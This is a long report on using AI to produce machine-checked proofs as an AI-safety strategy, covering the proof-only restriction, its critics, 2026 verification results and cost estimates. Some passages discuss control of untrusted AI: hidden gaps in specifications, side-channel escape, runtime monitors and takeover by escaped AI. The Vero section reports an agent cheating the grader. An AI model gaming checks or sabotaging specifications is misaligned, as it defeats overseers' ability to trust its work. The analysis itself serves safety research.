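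In her thesis, published in May, she writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become "less likely" and that the programme will concentrate on resilience instead. This is a larger concession than it sounds, because resilience was already the goal in 2024 and the agreement was supposed to provide the time to achieve it. Defences could have taken ten years to build, since nobody would have released unrestricted superhuman AI in the meantime. Now defenders have to keep up with AI that attackers can already use. The programme also no longer expects its method to govern how everyone uses powerful AI, and instead offers tools to organisations that want them.

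The new plan keeps the technical idea that AI produces software and designs people can check without trusting it, while people decide what the specifications require. The plan is easier to start because the value of each verified system depends less on what other countries do. Ammann hasn't given up on cooperation. Her profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, still describes her work as building the foundations for independently verifiable claims about AI, from chips to coordination among many parties.

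The plan also relies on AI for work that comes without a machine-checkable certificate. In 2024, Dalrymple wanted AI to help experts write the models and specifications, with people auditing the results. Ammann keeps this and adds tools that would draw out what people want and direct their attention to important decisions. The proof-only restriction would forbid all such help. An untrustworthy assistant could leave a gap in a specification and later exploit it with a valid proof. Ammann writes that the approach shouldn't require blind trust, but she lists two open questions: how much it depends on the AI being aligned and reliable, and whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

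Dalrymple, now the programme's technical adviser, was blunter in the July interview. He said that everything he did from 2022 to 2025 assumed that countries would coordinate to make every developer with enough computing power use a safe method. He no longer considers this feasible. He cited reports that China is working urgently to replace the machines of ASML, the Dutch company that makers of the most advanced chips depend on. He argued that even if the effort fails, China's leaders have enough reason to expect success that a general slowdown isn't in their interest. He added that an agreement would be easy if everyone believed the risk of catastrophe was 50 per cent or more, but that perceived risk, which is the probability of accident in his own model, has been falling since about 2024. He still thinks the United States and China could agree to restrict the most capable models to vetted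 organisations, since both could then continue to race.

His original timetable, from 2022, was five to ten years. He now says the method would have to be ready already to prevent dangerous superintelligence altogether, and the programme does not expect usable tools until the end of 2027. He would instead use them to limit the damage. He thinks cyber attacks are unusually easy to defend against in principle. For biological threats, he suggests verifying something much simpler than biology, for example a factory that makes protective masks. A superintelligence might design the factory, along with a proof that it can make nothing else, such as drones. Nobody would then need to prove which genetic sequences are harmless.

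Dalrymple now puts the chance of catastrophe below 5 per cent, mainly because he has come to believe that many AI systems are developing good values, a reason that has little to do with proofs. He admits that his evidence for this is too personal to pass on to anyone else. He also expects rogue AI, and hopes the good systems will form a stronger coalition against it, using formal tools to prove things to each other. A certificate could assure one member that another's code works as promised, but not that the other member is good, so the coalition would need some other way to decide whom to admit.

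## The view that verified outputs help but replace nothing

Some people who want AI to produce verified software think its advocates have promised too much. They would install the software and keep working on the safety of general-purpose AI as before, because they expect most of the danger to remain.

### Verified tools and the work left over

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintained Hypothesis, a software-testing library that about a million developers use. A programmer states a property that should always hold, such as that sorting a list twice gives the same result as sorting it once, and Hypothesis searches for inputs that break it. His talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes three gaps, between the properties people care about and the specification, between the specification and the implementation, and between the implementation and reality. A proof of correctness closes only the second.

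He doubts that anyone can verify a large AI model itself. Even a small one contains billions of numbers, far more than the tools can usefully handle. Computers also round those numbers, so a proof that treats them as exact doesn't apply to the model that runs. Ammann and Omohundro largely agree, and reply that they want to verify what the AI produces. The proof-only restriction also checks the AI's outputs, so this objection doesn't affect it.

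Hatfield-Dodds is "broadly a fan" of using AI to build verified tools, but says "it's not actually a substitute for working on AI safety". One of his arguments is that competition will keep people using machine learning for the jobs it does better than any explicit program, and somebody still has to deal with the risks there. Omohundro replies that an AI can still use machine learning to find a solution, as long as a proof comes with the result. This approach works only where people can write a specification, which excludes chatbots.

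His other argument is that users will turn tools into agents. Suppose a company releases a powerful AI that only answers questions. A user asks it for the best action, written as commands for a robot. The user's program sends the commands to the robot, reports the result to the AI and asks again. This loop takes only a few lines of code and makes the tool an agent, so a policy of building only tools doesn't prevent agents.

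This argument applies more to the AI than to its verified products. A verified sorting routine run in a loop only sorts more lists. Running the AI in a loop could still make it an agent, but under the proof-only restriction the loop would receive only certified commands. A user who wanted an unrestricted agent would have to bypass the checker, which is easy for anyone with their own copy of the model. The restriction therefore lasts only as long as everyone who has a copy wants it to. Omohundro seems to accept this. He says the problem would be simpler if powerful AI needed trillion-dollar data centres that governments could regulate, but he fears that models small enough to run on a phone may soon be able to cause harm. He proposes building infrastructure that such agents can't subvert, which would improve resilience but wouldn't make restrictions on AI more stable.

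### What a proof about a model leaves out

Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, NASA engineers used formal verification to check that software bugs wouldn't make the lander fail. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that this check didn't cover the descent or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis he cites attributes about 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 per cent to about 40.

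His argument has four premises:

1. A proof establishes facts about a formal model, and every model of the physical world is simplified and uncertain.
2. The worst AI threats involve human bodies, minds and societies, which nobody can model accurately or measure in enough detail.
3. AI is getting better at finding proofs, but modelling and specification are harder, and little suggests that AI will transform them soon.
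4. Even if the model is good, nothing straightforward shows that the machine in front of us is the one in the proof.

He concludes that formal verification is very unlikely to provide strong guarantees against the major AI threats in the near term. He still expects it to make cars, drones and power plants more reliable.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which Dickson draws on, explains why so much work comes before the proof. A verification tool needs formal descriptions of the system, its environment and the property to prove. For a chatbot that must never misinform, the environment includes everyone who might read or repost an answer. The property is also hard to describe formally, since even a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. Measurement is another obstacle. Google scientists spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced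 1.4 petabytes of data. Mapping a whole brain in the same detail would produce about 1.4 billion terabytes.

AI has since become far better at proofs, as Dickson's third premise allows. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) supports machine-checked proof as a way to oversee AI, but leaves it to people to judge whether they have asked the right question. Dickson is less convincing on why AI won't help with models. He reasons that an artificial general intelligence would only match a human expert, and that experts have already spent millions of hours on these problems. But a thousand times as many experts could do decades of work in weeks, unless they had to wait for experiments, as biologists often do.

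### Models that are vague but never wrong

Ammann accepts that proofs are about models. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, she replies that a model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. It might state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, without predicting the exact value. This is called *sound over-approximation*. The model allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. Let R be everything the real system can do, M everything the model allows, and S everything that is safe. Then

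if R ⊆ M and M ⊆ S, then R ⊆ S.

The AI can prove that M lies within S. People have to establish that R lies within M, from measurements and engineering knowledge.

Suppose the water in a tank must stay below 50 degrees. Once a minute, a controller reads the thermometer, switches the heater off if the reading is 45 or more, and otherwise switches it on. The engineers know only that the thermometer is never wrong by more than 1 degree, that the heater never adds more than 2 degrees in a minute, and that the water doesn't warm up when the heater is off. If the heater is on, the last reading was below 45, so the water was below 46 at that reading and stays below 48 until the next one. Water that starts below 50 degrees therefore stays below 50. The engineers don't need to know the water's exact starting temperature or volume, which partly answers Dickson's worry about measurement.

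The approach can fail because the model is too vague or because it is wrong. If the thermometer could be wrong by 5 degrees and the heater could add 10 in a minute, a model that allowed for both would be true, but it would only prove that the water gets no hotter than 60 degrees, which is not enough to show the tank is safe. If a faulty heater added 6 degrees in a minute, the original proof would still be valid, but its model of the heater would be wrong and the water could reach almost 52 degrees.

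Critics expect one or the other to happen with anything more complicated than a tank. A commenter on Ammann's essay, who had attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. The commenter added that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the method is feasible, but the dangers of current AI to argue that it is important. Ammann's own example is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. She writes that this was good enough to beat most people, but acknowledges that nobody had proved a limit on the simulation's error. The robot is evidence that crude models can be useful, but not that people can guarantee they are never wrong.

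Ammann would also use a *runtime monitor*, a program that compares the model's predictions with sensor readings. If the water warmed by 3 degrees in a minute, one of the engineers' assumptions would be false, and the monitor would switch to a cautious backup, which here could cut the power. In one version, engineers verify, a couple of steps ahead, that the backup could still recover from wherever an advanced controller takes the system. They don't have to prove that the advanced controller will always be safe, so proofs that cover only short periods, which Dickson regards as a limitation, would be enough.

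The guarantee assumes that R lies within M, and the monitor watches for signs that this is false. So the same commenter wasn't quite fair to think that monitoring, though an excellent idea, would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. Cutting the power makes a water tank safe, but no backup can make a stolen password secret again, so monitoring can help only if the error shows up early enough and the backup can undo or limit the damage.

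Martinez Suñe objects that Dickson attacks a promise of zero failures, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a known maximum probability of failure. Dickson replies that for the worst threats, that maximum would have to be close to zero, because one failure could be a disaster and adversaries would be trying to cause it. He adds that even a guarantee with 50 per cent confidence would probably need almost as detailed a model as one with nearly 100 per cent. This isn't true of every system, since a few crude limits were enough for certainty about the tank. Nobody has found similarly simple limits on how a person will respond to an argument.

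Omohundro replied to Dickson that people already trust about five million bridges because engineers follow well-tested design rules, and that an AI could prove its bridge follows them too. A reader objected that the rules work because engineers want their bridges to stand. A designer who wanted a collapse could obey every rule and still cause one by exploiting whatever the rules leave out. This is a serious problem for the proof-only restriction, which is meant to let people use designs from an AI that may want the bridge to fall. Omohundro agrees that current rules wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary, and wants much stricter ones.

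Dickson's fourth premise matters less for software that people run themselves, because they can check the certificate against the file they are about to run. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't tell which program is answering without something like Ammann's signatures and tamper-resistant hardware. Dickson expects proofs about physical systems to require continuous inspection, which he doubts AI developers would allow.

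### Whether a system without a proof is unsafe

Dickson asks whether people can obtain proofs, while Omohundro expects complex systems without them to be unsafe. Omohundro therefore concludes that developers should not expose the public to a system unless they can prove limits on its danger. But if both are right, people will depend on many dangerous systems that nobody can certify.

Omohundro's stronger claim, that every safe system has a proof of safety, holds for a computer with a fixed amount of memory but not for programs in general. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent, fixed list of axioms that covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Some of these have the form "no whole number has property P", where a program can test any given number for P. A program that tests 0, 1, 2 and so on, and erases the disk if it finds a number with property P, is safe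 because it will never find one. But a proof of its safety would also prove the statement, which is impossible from those axioms.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states this kind of limit in its title. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a related limit from the amount of information in individual cases. This second limit applies to any sound verification system whose proofs a computer could list one by one, however fast the computer is.

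These theorems matter little in practice. Omohundro wants engineers to design systems that are easy to verify, so they can avoid programs like the one above. The theorems mean that a proof-only restriction would reject some safe programs, but they wouldn't cause it to accept an unsafe one.

### A solid part in a leaky system

Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter on formal methods and AI security, is closer to the advocates of resilience but makes more modest claims for proofs. Dougherty argued in 2025 that attackers can get round a proof by exploiting whatever the specification omits, or by using side channels, such as a computer's response time or electricity use. Most systems also contain parts that nobody has verified. So even if one module is completely secure, the whole system still has weaknesses, and verification is one layer of defence among several. Security engineers compare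 such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, because an attack gets through only if the holes in every layer line up.

Dougherty still considers the layer valuable. More secure power grids and communication software would make it harder for an AI that had copied itself to outside computers to take over, and the threat of such an AI could justify security measures that are too expensive to justify against ordinary criminals. Dougherty also supports letting an AI affect the world only through code that it has proved correct. A sufficiently powerful AI could probably still escape through a side channel, but Dougherty is betting that AI will become far better than people at writing proofs before it becomes that dangerous.

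Omohundro agrees that a flaw at one level can spread to others, but hopes to fix this with more proofs. He wants the makers of self-driving cars to provide a machine-checkable certificate for each level, from the chips upwards, though he admits that the AI and its social setting are harder than the rest. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues that engineers should aim for the safe use of AI within a whole system instead of trying to make the AI itself safe. This is closer to Dougherty's view than to Hatfield-Dodds's, since Hatfield-Dodds considers work on the safety of general AI indispensable.

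This doesn't settle whether verified outputs have decisive value. If the world's safety depends on both secure infrastructure and trustworthy AI, either could decide the outcome, although neither could replace the other.

### Where the three views part

The disagreement between those who think a proof machine would be useless, those who hope for resilience and those who hold this middle position comes down to eight questions:

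1. How much software can AI verify now? Hopes for resilience depend on its doing for operating systems what it has done for theorems.
2. What would it cost to verify the software that society depends on, and who would pay?
3. Does verified software favour defenders? Ammann hopes it will end the cycle of finding and patching bugs, while Dougherty expects attackers to look for other ways in.
4. Can certificates cover chips, power grids and other physical systems? One dispute is over what a DNA synthesiser could be proved not to make.
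5. Does machine-checked mathematics change anything outside mathematics? Yudkowsky's Bob thought it would make little difference.
6. How much do people need research judgment and strategic advice, which nobody knows how to specify?
7. Could an AI, or the person using it, do serious harm with outputs that pass every check?
8. Would anyone keep to the restriction while competitors used AI without it?

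## How much software AI can now verify

In September 2025, the largest test of AI-written verified code consisted mostly of single functions. By November 2026, AI had written proofs about a small operating-system kernel, the cryptography in a popular messaging app and the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The later results matter more for resilience because they concern software people already use.

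### From single functions to whole repositories

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, published 12,504 formal specifications and tested nine language models on those that passed their quality checks. A model received a specification and had to return a program with a proof that the program met it. In one task, the model had to write a function that adds two numbers written as lists of binary digits. The specification requires the output to contain only 0s and 1s and to represent the sum of the inputs. On most tasks, a model had five attempts and saw the checker's error messages after each failure.

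The models solved 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny (a language designed for verification), 44 per cent in Verus (a tool for verifying Rust programs) and 27 per cent in Lean. These figures count a task as solved if at least one model succeeded. The best single model in each language solved 68, 31 and 18 per cent respectively.

Dafny and Verus use an automatic solver for most of the proof, so the AI only has to supply hints, such as a fact that stays true on every pass through a loop. In Lean, the AI has to choose the proof steps itself. Verus is harder than Dafny partly because its programs use Rust's ordinary integers, which have a maximum size, so the proof must also show that no calculation exceeds it. Bursuc and colleagues add that models had less Verus code to learn from, because Verus is newer, and had learned Lean mainly from mathematics. Most of the large software proofs of 2026 nevertheless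 use Lean or Rocq, which works similarly.

The tasks were small, typically under 100 lines of code. Among the successful answers the team read, about 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 per cent had specifications that AI had translated badly from another language.

Scores on small tasks rose quickly. On DafnyBench, where the program already exists and the AI adds only the hints, the best score rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent by September 2025. Researchers have since made the tests harder. The system in *AxDafny* (2026) produced verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty problems from programming contests. When its developers ran the 52 programs on the contests' tests, six passed, 44 were too slow and two used too much memory. Some of the slowness may come from translating the programs into Python to run them, but the AI also had to prove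 only that the output was correct, not that the code was fast, as with the sorting routine.

Other tests use whole software projects. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) takes 500 theorems from existing Lean projects. By July, the leading agent had proved 94 per cent of them, according to *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026). However, people had already written the code and stated the theorems. Specialised tools may not be necessary, since *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that general coding agents such as Claude Code did better than such tools on Rocq proofs.

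In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) had agents write the code as well as the proofs. They turned 43 real projects, including smart contracts and distributed systems, into Lean repositories with 2,705 specifications, and gave each agent 90 minutes per repository. The best agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, proved 87 per cent of the specifications but completed only 27 repositories. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight, though it was often still writing proofs when time ran out. There were ten repositories that no agent completed.

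The unproved specifications tended to depend on the same few missing *invariants*, properties that every operation in a program preserves. A bank's software might need the invariant that transfers never change the total amount of money. If the agent doesn't find it, many proofs about separate operations fail. In the repositories that agents completed, nearly three quarters of the proof text was helper theorems, most of which supported several specifications. Agents usually settled on their code early, and when they got stuck, they kept working on the proofs instead of changing the code to make it easier to verify.

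GPT-5.5 also tried to cheat, and the grader rejected its work for this reason on about 14 per cent of the specifications it failed. Ye and colleagues had to guard against more than invalid proofs, because Lean has a feature that means its checker can accept a proof about one definition while the computer runs another. Anyone using a proof-only restriction would have to ban features like this or require proofs about the compiled program instead.

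### Proofs about programs people already use

A team without a benchmark's ready-made specifications has to get them elsewhere, and the value of its proof depends largely on the source. *lf-lean* describes how Theorem, a company that works on AI and formal verification, used the original program as the specification. Its AI agents translated all 1,276 statements in a textbook from Rocq to Lean. For each statement, a tool automatically generated a theorem stating that the translation was equivalent to the original. People had to define equivalence only once, so a longer book would not have needed more specifications written by hand.

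The agents translated 97 per cent without help. Six difficult statements blocked the rest, and people spent about 15 hours solving them. Theorem estimates that the job would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand. Theorem also found that agents always failed when they attempted more than nine interdependent statements at once, so the agents worked on one statement at a time and relied on those they had already verified. The book contained 6,000 lines of Rocq statements, but the proofs ran to 215,000 lines.

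People could use the same method to move old C programs into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. But a faithful translation would also reproduce the original's mistakes, so equivalence would be the wrong specification for a program that does the wrong thing.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much larger project that Theorem then undertook with Anthropic. The specifications came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs and watching for crashes. Each test already contains a rough specification that the program shouldn't crash on a given input. The researchers generalised this to every input under 64 megabytes, and Claude proved it for 239 tests across 123 libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test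 Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proven property is that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), almost 14 times the length of its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Most of the theorems are modest, and a program that decompressed a photograph into the wrong picture without crashing would satisfy them. They also don't cover functions that the tests never call, and they apply to versions of the libraries compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design that few phones or servers use. Claude proved a stronger result about zlib, a widely used compression format. It showed that the Linux kernel's zlib code complies with RFC 1950, the format's published standard, according to a Russian news report (OpenNET, *Аnthropic развивает технику для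 формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026).

Cryptographic software needs proofs of more than the absence of crashes, because a library can leak a secret without crashing. The Beneficial AI Foundation's Signal Shot project aims to verify the code behind the messaging app Signal, mainly by translating it from Rust into Lean and having AI prove theorems about the translation. Slides by Tegmark show that the project has divided the work into parts, some as small as a single function that multiplies polynomials. Part of the underlying cryptography stays in Rust, with its Verus proofs written next to the code.

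*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) announced broader proofs about Signal's main library on 10 November. The team, from Google DeepMind and Google, worked on the unmodified library compiled for ARM, the kind of processor in nearly all phones. The proofs cover the handshake in which two people's devices agree on a secret key, and the procedure that keeps replacing the key as they talk. One theorem establishes *forward secrecy*, which means someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. Another establishes that a conversation becomes private again some time after such a theft.

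AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The theorems depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which consist of the specifications and a formal description of the processor. The proofs don't cover the rest of the phone. An attacker who controls its operating system can read messages on the screen without breaking any encryption.

### An operating system and a proof checker

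In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) of MIT verified xv6, a small operating system that students use to learn how Unix works. Its kernel, the part that controls the hardware and shares it among programs, has 6,657 lines of code. With Claude's help, they took 102 days, including the time to build their verification framework, whereas earlier verified kernels such as seL4 took teams of experts many person-years. They also found 11 bugs in xv6, which was not designed with verification in mind.

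One of their theorems is that if a user types "echo hello world", the command to print those words, the system can then print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. To prove even this simple-looking result, they had to rule out any relevant mistake in how eight processor cores share memory, how the disk interrupts them and how the system restarts after a power cut. They proved it about the exact bytes that the compiler produced, so the proof doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. The kernel's own invariants hold even while an unverified program runs in its sandbox.

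The theorem restricts what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a system that froze at start-up would also satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 and confirmed that it does respond. They haven't yet proved that one program can't leak data to another, which is much of what an engineer would want to know about an operating system that several people share.

The researchers designed the framework and many of the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents added up to about three times the length of their paper. They did not read the proofs, which run to about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The project shows what AI can do with two experts directing it, and most software companies don't have two such experts. An agent that had to find the same invariants alone might have failed, as the agents did on the hardest *Vero* repositories.

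xv6 runs on RISC-V, which is simpler to describe formally than the x86 processors in most servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof about x86. It covers everything that one program, compiled together with the standard C library, does while running on Linux. Leip's team also relied on a combination of frontier models and expert guidance.

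Claude has also verified a checker for Lean proofs, the kind of program that most of these guarantees depend on. After the soundness bugs of summer 2026, Lean's developers added several independent checkers to the standard release. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under heavy supervision by the researcher Joachim Breitner. If set theory is consistent, con-leche's algorithm can't accept a proof of a contradiction. The official checker had to verify Claude's consistency proof, so the guarantee still requires some trust in the official checker.

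A bug in Lean's compiler could still make con-leche behave incorrectly, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the Rust version follows the same algorithm. An attacker would now probably need a proof that exploits matching bugs in two unrelated compilers.

### Irving's predictions for 2027

In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving predicted three much larger proofs by the end of 2027, each with a probability above 80 per cent: that the compilers clang and gcc are correct, that Linux has no memory errors, and that a whole chip inside a major company is correct. He also predicted that AI will write part of the specifications.

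Clang and gcc compile most of the world's C and C++ software, and each has millions of lines of code. The closest anyone has come to verifying either is building new compilers designed for verification. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes one that AI agents built as part of a larger project. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) cites two more: Axon, built with Lean and Claude Code, and Solidus, which compiles programs for the Ethereum blockchain. The designer of a new compiler can leave out any feature that is too difficult to verify, while a proof about gcc has to deal with features accumulated over decades.

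This prediction matters less than it once would have, because the proofs about xv6, Signal and the OSS-Fuzz libraries apply to compiled code, so they hold whether or not the compiler is correct. But recompiling a program changes the compiled code, so at least part of the proof has to be redone, whereas a proof about gcc would cover every program it compiles.

Linux has about 40 million lines of code, roughly 6,000 times as many as the xv6 kernel, although any one computer uses only a fraction of them. The absence of memory errors is convenient to prove at this scale because its definition is the same for every part of the kernel, so nobody has to specify what each part is for. The 180 million lines of proof for the OSS-Fuzz libraries suggest that length alone is no longer a serious obstacle.

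Hardware may be a greater obstacle. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to formally describe each device that xv6 uses, little more than serial ports and a disk controller. Linux works with thousands of devices, many of which can write directly to memory. A proof for one stripped-down version of Linux by the end of 2027 seems plausible on the current evidence, but one that includes all its drivers would be a much larger achievement. Whether Irving turns out to be right may depend on which of these counts as "Linux".

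Hickey's project is again the clearest sign of progress for chips. In five weeks, he directed AI agents, using ordinary consumer subscriptions, to build everything from application code to a RISC-V processor. He then sent the processor to be manufactured in a production run shared by many small designers. No person wrote the circuit description or reviewed the proofs. The guarantee is a chain of separate checks, from Lean proofs to an automatic comparison of circuits. A major company's chip would be far more complicated, and if the company kept the proof to itself, outsiders might never learn that the prediction had come true.

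### Specifications written by AI

Irving's caveat matters a great deal for an AI that nobody trusts, because the proof-only restriction assumes that people choose the specification. Some developers already let AI choose it. In *Lean Squad*, Don Syme (2026) describes his system at GitHub, which studies a program, decides what to prove, writes the specifications and proves them with almost no human labour. On three real projects, it produced more than 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone's autopilot. It is useful for finding bugs, but the drone's owner can't tell from the number of theorems which dangers they rule out.

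*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier team's method, in which a model writes a program in Dafny and then converts it to Python. With Claude Opus 4.7, Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the answers to a standard set of simple problems, but 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs stated no requirement on their output. The verifier had checked those programs only for such things as whether they would eventually stop, so the 99.1 per cent figure greatly overstates how many programs were shown to be correct.

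Their own system requires each verified program to refer to a separate specification, which one AI agent writes and others must satisfy. On a set of contest problems in Rust, about 15 per cent of the programs that passed verification still failed hidden tests, which suggests that many of the specifications missed part of the problem. The system succeeded in 7.8 per cent of all attempts, including those that never produced a verified program. The best previously published score on these problems was 5.5 per cent, for GPT-5.5. Both scores are far below those on benchmarks that supply the specification, even though the programs are short.

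None of these models had any apparent reason to write a bad specification, but a hostile AI could have one. Existing specifications, such as OSS-Fuzz's tests or the zlib standard, give a hostile AI less opportunity to leave a gap, but most software has nothing as precise as the zlib standard. For Signal, an AI agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, and the prover agents could not change them once people had approved them. Reviewers of such specifications must understand both cryptography and formal logic.

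## What it would cost to verify the world's critical software

Any estimate has to start from the effort a few teams of experts put into verifying important programs by hand, before AI could write proofs. The best-known case is seL4, a small operating-system kernel built for security. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), a summary of Kleppmann's article, reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

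Those 20 person-years cover only the proof. The developers attributed about nine of them to general tools and libraries, which later projects could reuse. Dougherty estimates that writing the kernel took about four more. Some accounts put the kernel at 9,300 lines because they include about 600 lines of assembly code, which the original proof assumed to be correct. seL4 cost roughly $350 to $400 a line, or $3 million to $4 million in all.

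CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that it translates programs faithfully, took six person-years. Its proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). CompCert is a small program for specialists, and most of the software society depends on is far larger.

### Why an exponent decides the answer

The price of verifying Linux's 40 million lines depends on how costs grow with size. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* derives a rule from the few measurements that exist. The effort of writing a proof grows in proportion to the proof's length. That length grows with the square of the specification's length. The specification, at least for parts of seL4, grows in proportion to the code. Together these imply that a program twice as long takes four times the effort:

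effort = P(n/L)² / s

In this formula, n is the number of lines in the new program, and s is how many times faster AI makes the work. P and L are rounded figures from seL4: 20 person-years and 10,000 lines. The formula leaves out the effort of writing the specification.

With a budget of B person-years, the longest program that can be verified has n = L√(Bs/P) lines. The essay sets B at 7,500, a 2008 estimate of the person-years spent writing the Linux kernel. Without AI, that budget covers 10,000 × √375, or about 190,000 lines. A tenfold speed-up raises the limit to about 610,000 lines. A hundredfold speed-up raises it only tenfold, to about 1.9 million, because the limit grows with the square root of the speed-up.

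If effort instead grew in direct proportion to size, the prospects for Linux would be completely different:

| How effort grows with size | Person-years for Linux without AI | Speed-up needed to fit the budget |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion (exponent 1) | 80,000 | 11 |
| Exponent 1.5 | 5.1 million | 675 |
| With the square (exponent 2) | 320 million | 43,000 |

Under the proportional rule, verifying Linux at $400 a line would cost $16 billion, which a rich country could afford. Under the square law, it would cost 4,000 times as much, or $64 trillion, which is more than even the $50 trillion that Tegmark and Omohundro mention.

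The evidence for the square law is thin. It joins three separate correlations, relies heavily on seL4, and extends the result to a program 4,000 times as long. CompCert doesn't fit the law. At the essay's figure of 46,000 lines, the square law predicts about 420 person-years and the proportional rule predicts 92, but the proof took six. The line count is hard to interpret because CompCert's developers wrote much of the compiler and its proof in the same language. But even if only a quarter of those lines were compiler, the square law would predict about 26 person-years.

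The design of the two programs probably explains much of the difference. A compiler translates a program in a series of passes, and its developers can prove each pass correct mostly separately. In a kernel, many operations change the same tables in memory, so a proof about one operation has to show that the operation preserves everything the others rely on.

Modular design can therefore reduce the exponent from 2 to 1. Suppose engineers divide a program of n lines into modules of m lines, and prove each module correct using only short descriptions of its neighbours. Each of the n/m modules takes P(m/L)² person-years, so the total is P × n × m/L², which grows in proportion to n as long as the modules stay the same size. Linux in 4,000 modules of 10,000 lines would take 80,000 person-years, plus the work of proving that the modules fit together. That extra work could be large, because nobody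 designed Linux to be verified one module at a time.

### What the AI projects of 2026 do to the estimate

The essay forecast that, without a major effort, AI would make verification 3 to 10 times faster over the next few years. It reported speed-ups of 100 times or more on competition mathematics. For ordinary programming, the evidence ranged from a 56 per cent speed-up to a 19 per cent slowdown.

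Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof of the xv6 kernel suggests that this forecast was too low. Two people working full time for 102 days put in a little over half a person-year. For a kernel of 6,657 lines, the square law predicts 8.9 person-years by hand and the proportional rule 13.3, so AI made the work about 16 or 24 times faster. The comparison is crude because the xv6 and seL4 proofs establish different theorems. It probably doesn't overstate the speedup much, because xv6 runs on several processor cores at once, and the multi-core version of seL4 was still unverified when the essay appeared.

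Even with this speed-up, the estimate still depends mainly on the exponent. A 16-fold speed-up leaves 20 million person-years of work for Linux under the square law, while a 24-fold speed-up leaves about 3,300 under the proportional rule, less than half the essay's budget.

The proofs for the 123 OSS-Fuzz libraries can't show which rule is right. OpenNET gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Claude proved hundreds of such programs separately, so the total grew with the number of programs, and no single proof covered anything close to the size of Linux. The ratio of proof to code in xv6 is about 240 to 1, ten times that of seL4, but AI agents write longer proofs than people do. A real test would be to prove the same kind of theorem about programs of 10,000, 100,000 and a million lines and record the cost of each.

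When agents write the proofs, the cost of computing may matter more than person-years. Suppose a line of proof averages 15 tokens, the fragments of text AI companies charge for, and a million tokens of output cost $25. Writing out Claude's 180 million lines would then cost about $68,000. But agents also use tokens to read code, reason and make attempts that fail. If they used a hundred tokens for every one they kept, the total would be about $6.8 million, or $55,000 per library. The price and the hundred-to-one ratio are assumptions, but the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more before computing cost as much per library as a small team of experts for a year.

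### The ratio of proving to writing

Dougherty proposes a measure that would make such estimates less speculative. The *verification burden* is the cost of proving a program correct divided by the cost of writing it with only basic tests. If an AI agent uses 100 tokens to write a function and 1,000 to prove it correct, the burden is 10. seL4 took 20 person-years to prove and four to program, so its burden is 5.

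A firm's decision depends on this ratio as well as the price of AI. If a program costs C to write and the burden is b, the verified program costs C(1 + b). Suppose the burden is 9 and AI cuts the cost of writing a program by 90 per cent. The verified program then costs as much as the unverified one used to. The firm could get proofs for its old budget, but competitors that skipped them would spend a tenth as much.

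Dougherty expects the burden to vary by a factor of 3 to 10 between problems in one area and by 10 to 100 between areas, but bases this on intuition and toy problems. Developers rarely publish how many tokens went into the code and how many into the proof, although their software could easily record both. Measuring this ratio would also test the square law. The number of tokens needed to write code grows roughly in proportion to its length, so under the square law the burden would double whenever a program doubled in size. If the burden stays flat as programs grow, the square law is wrong.

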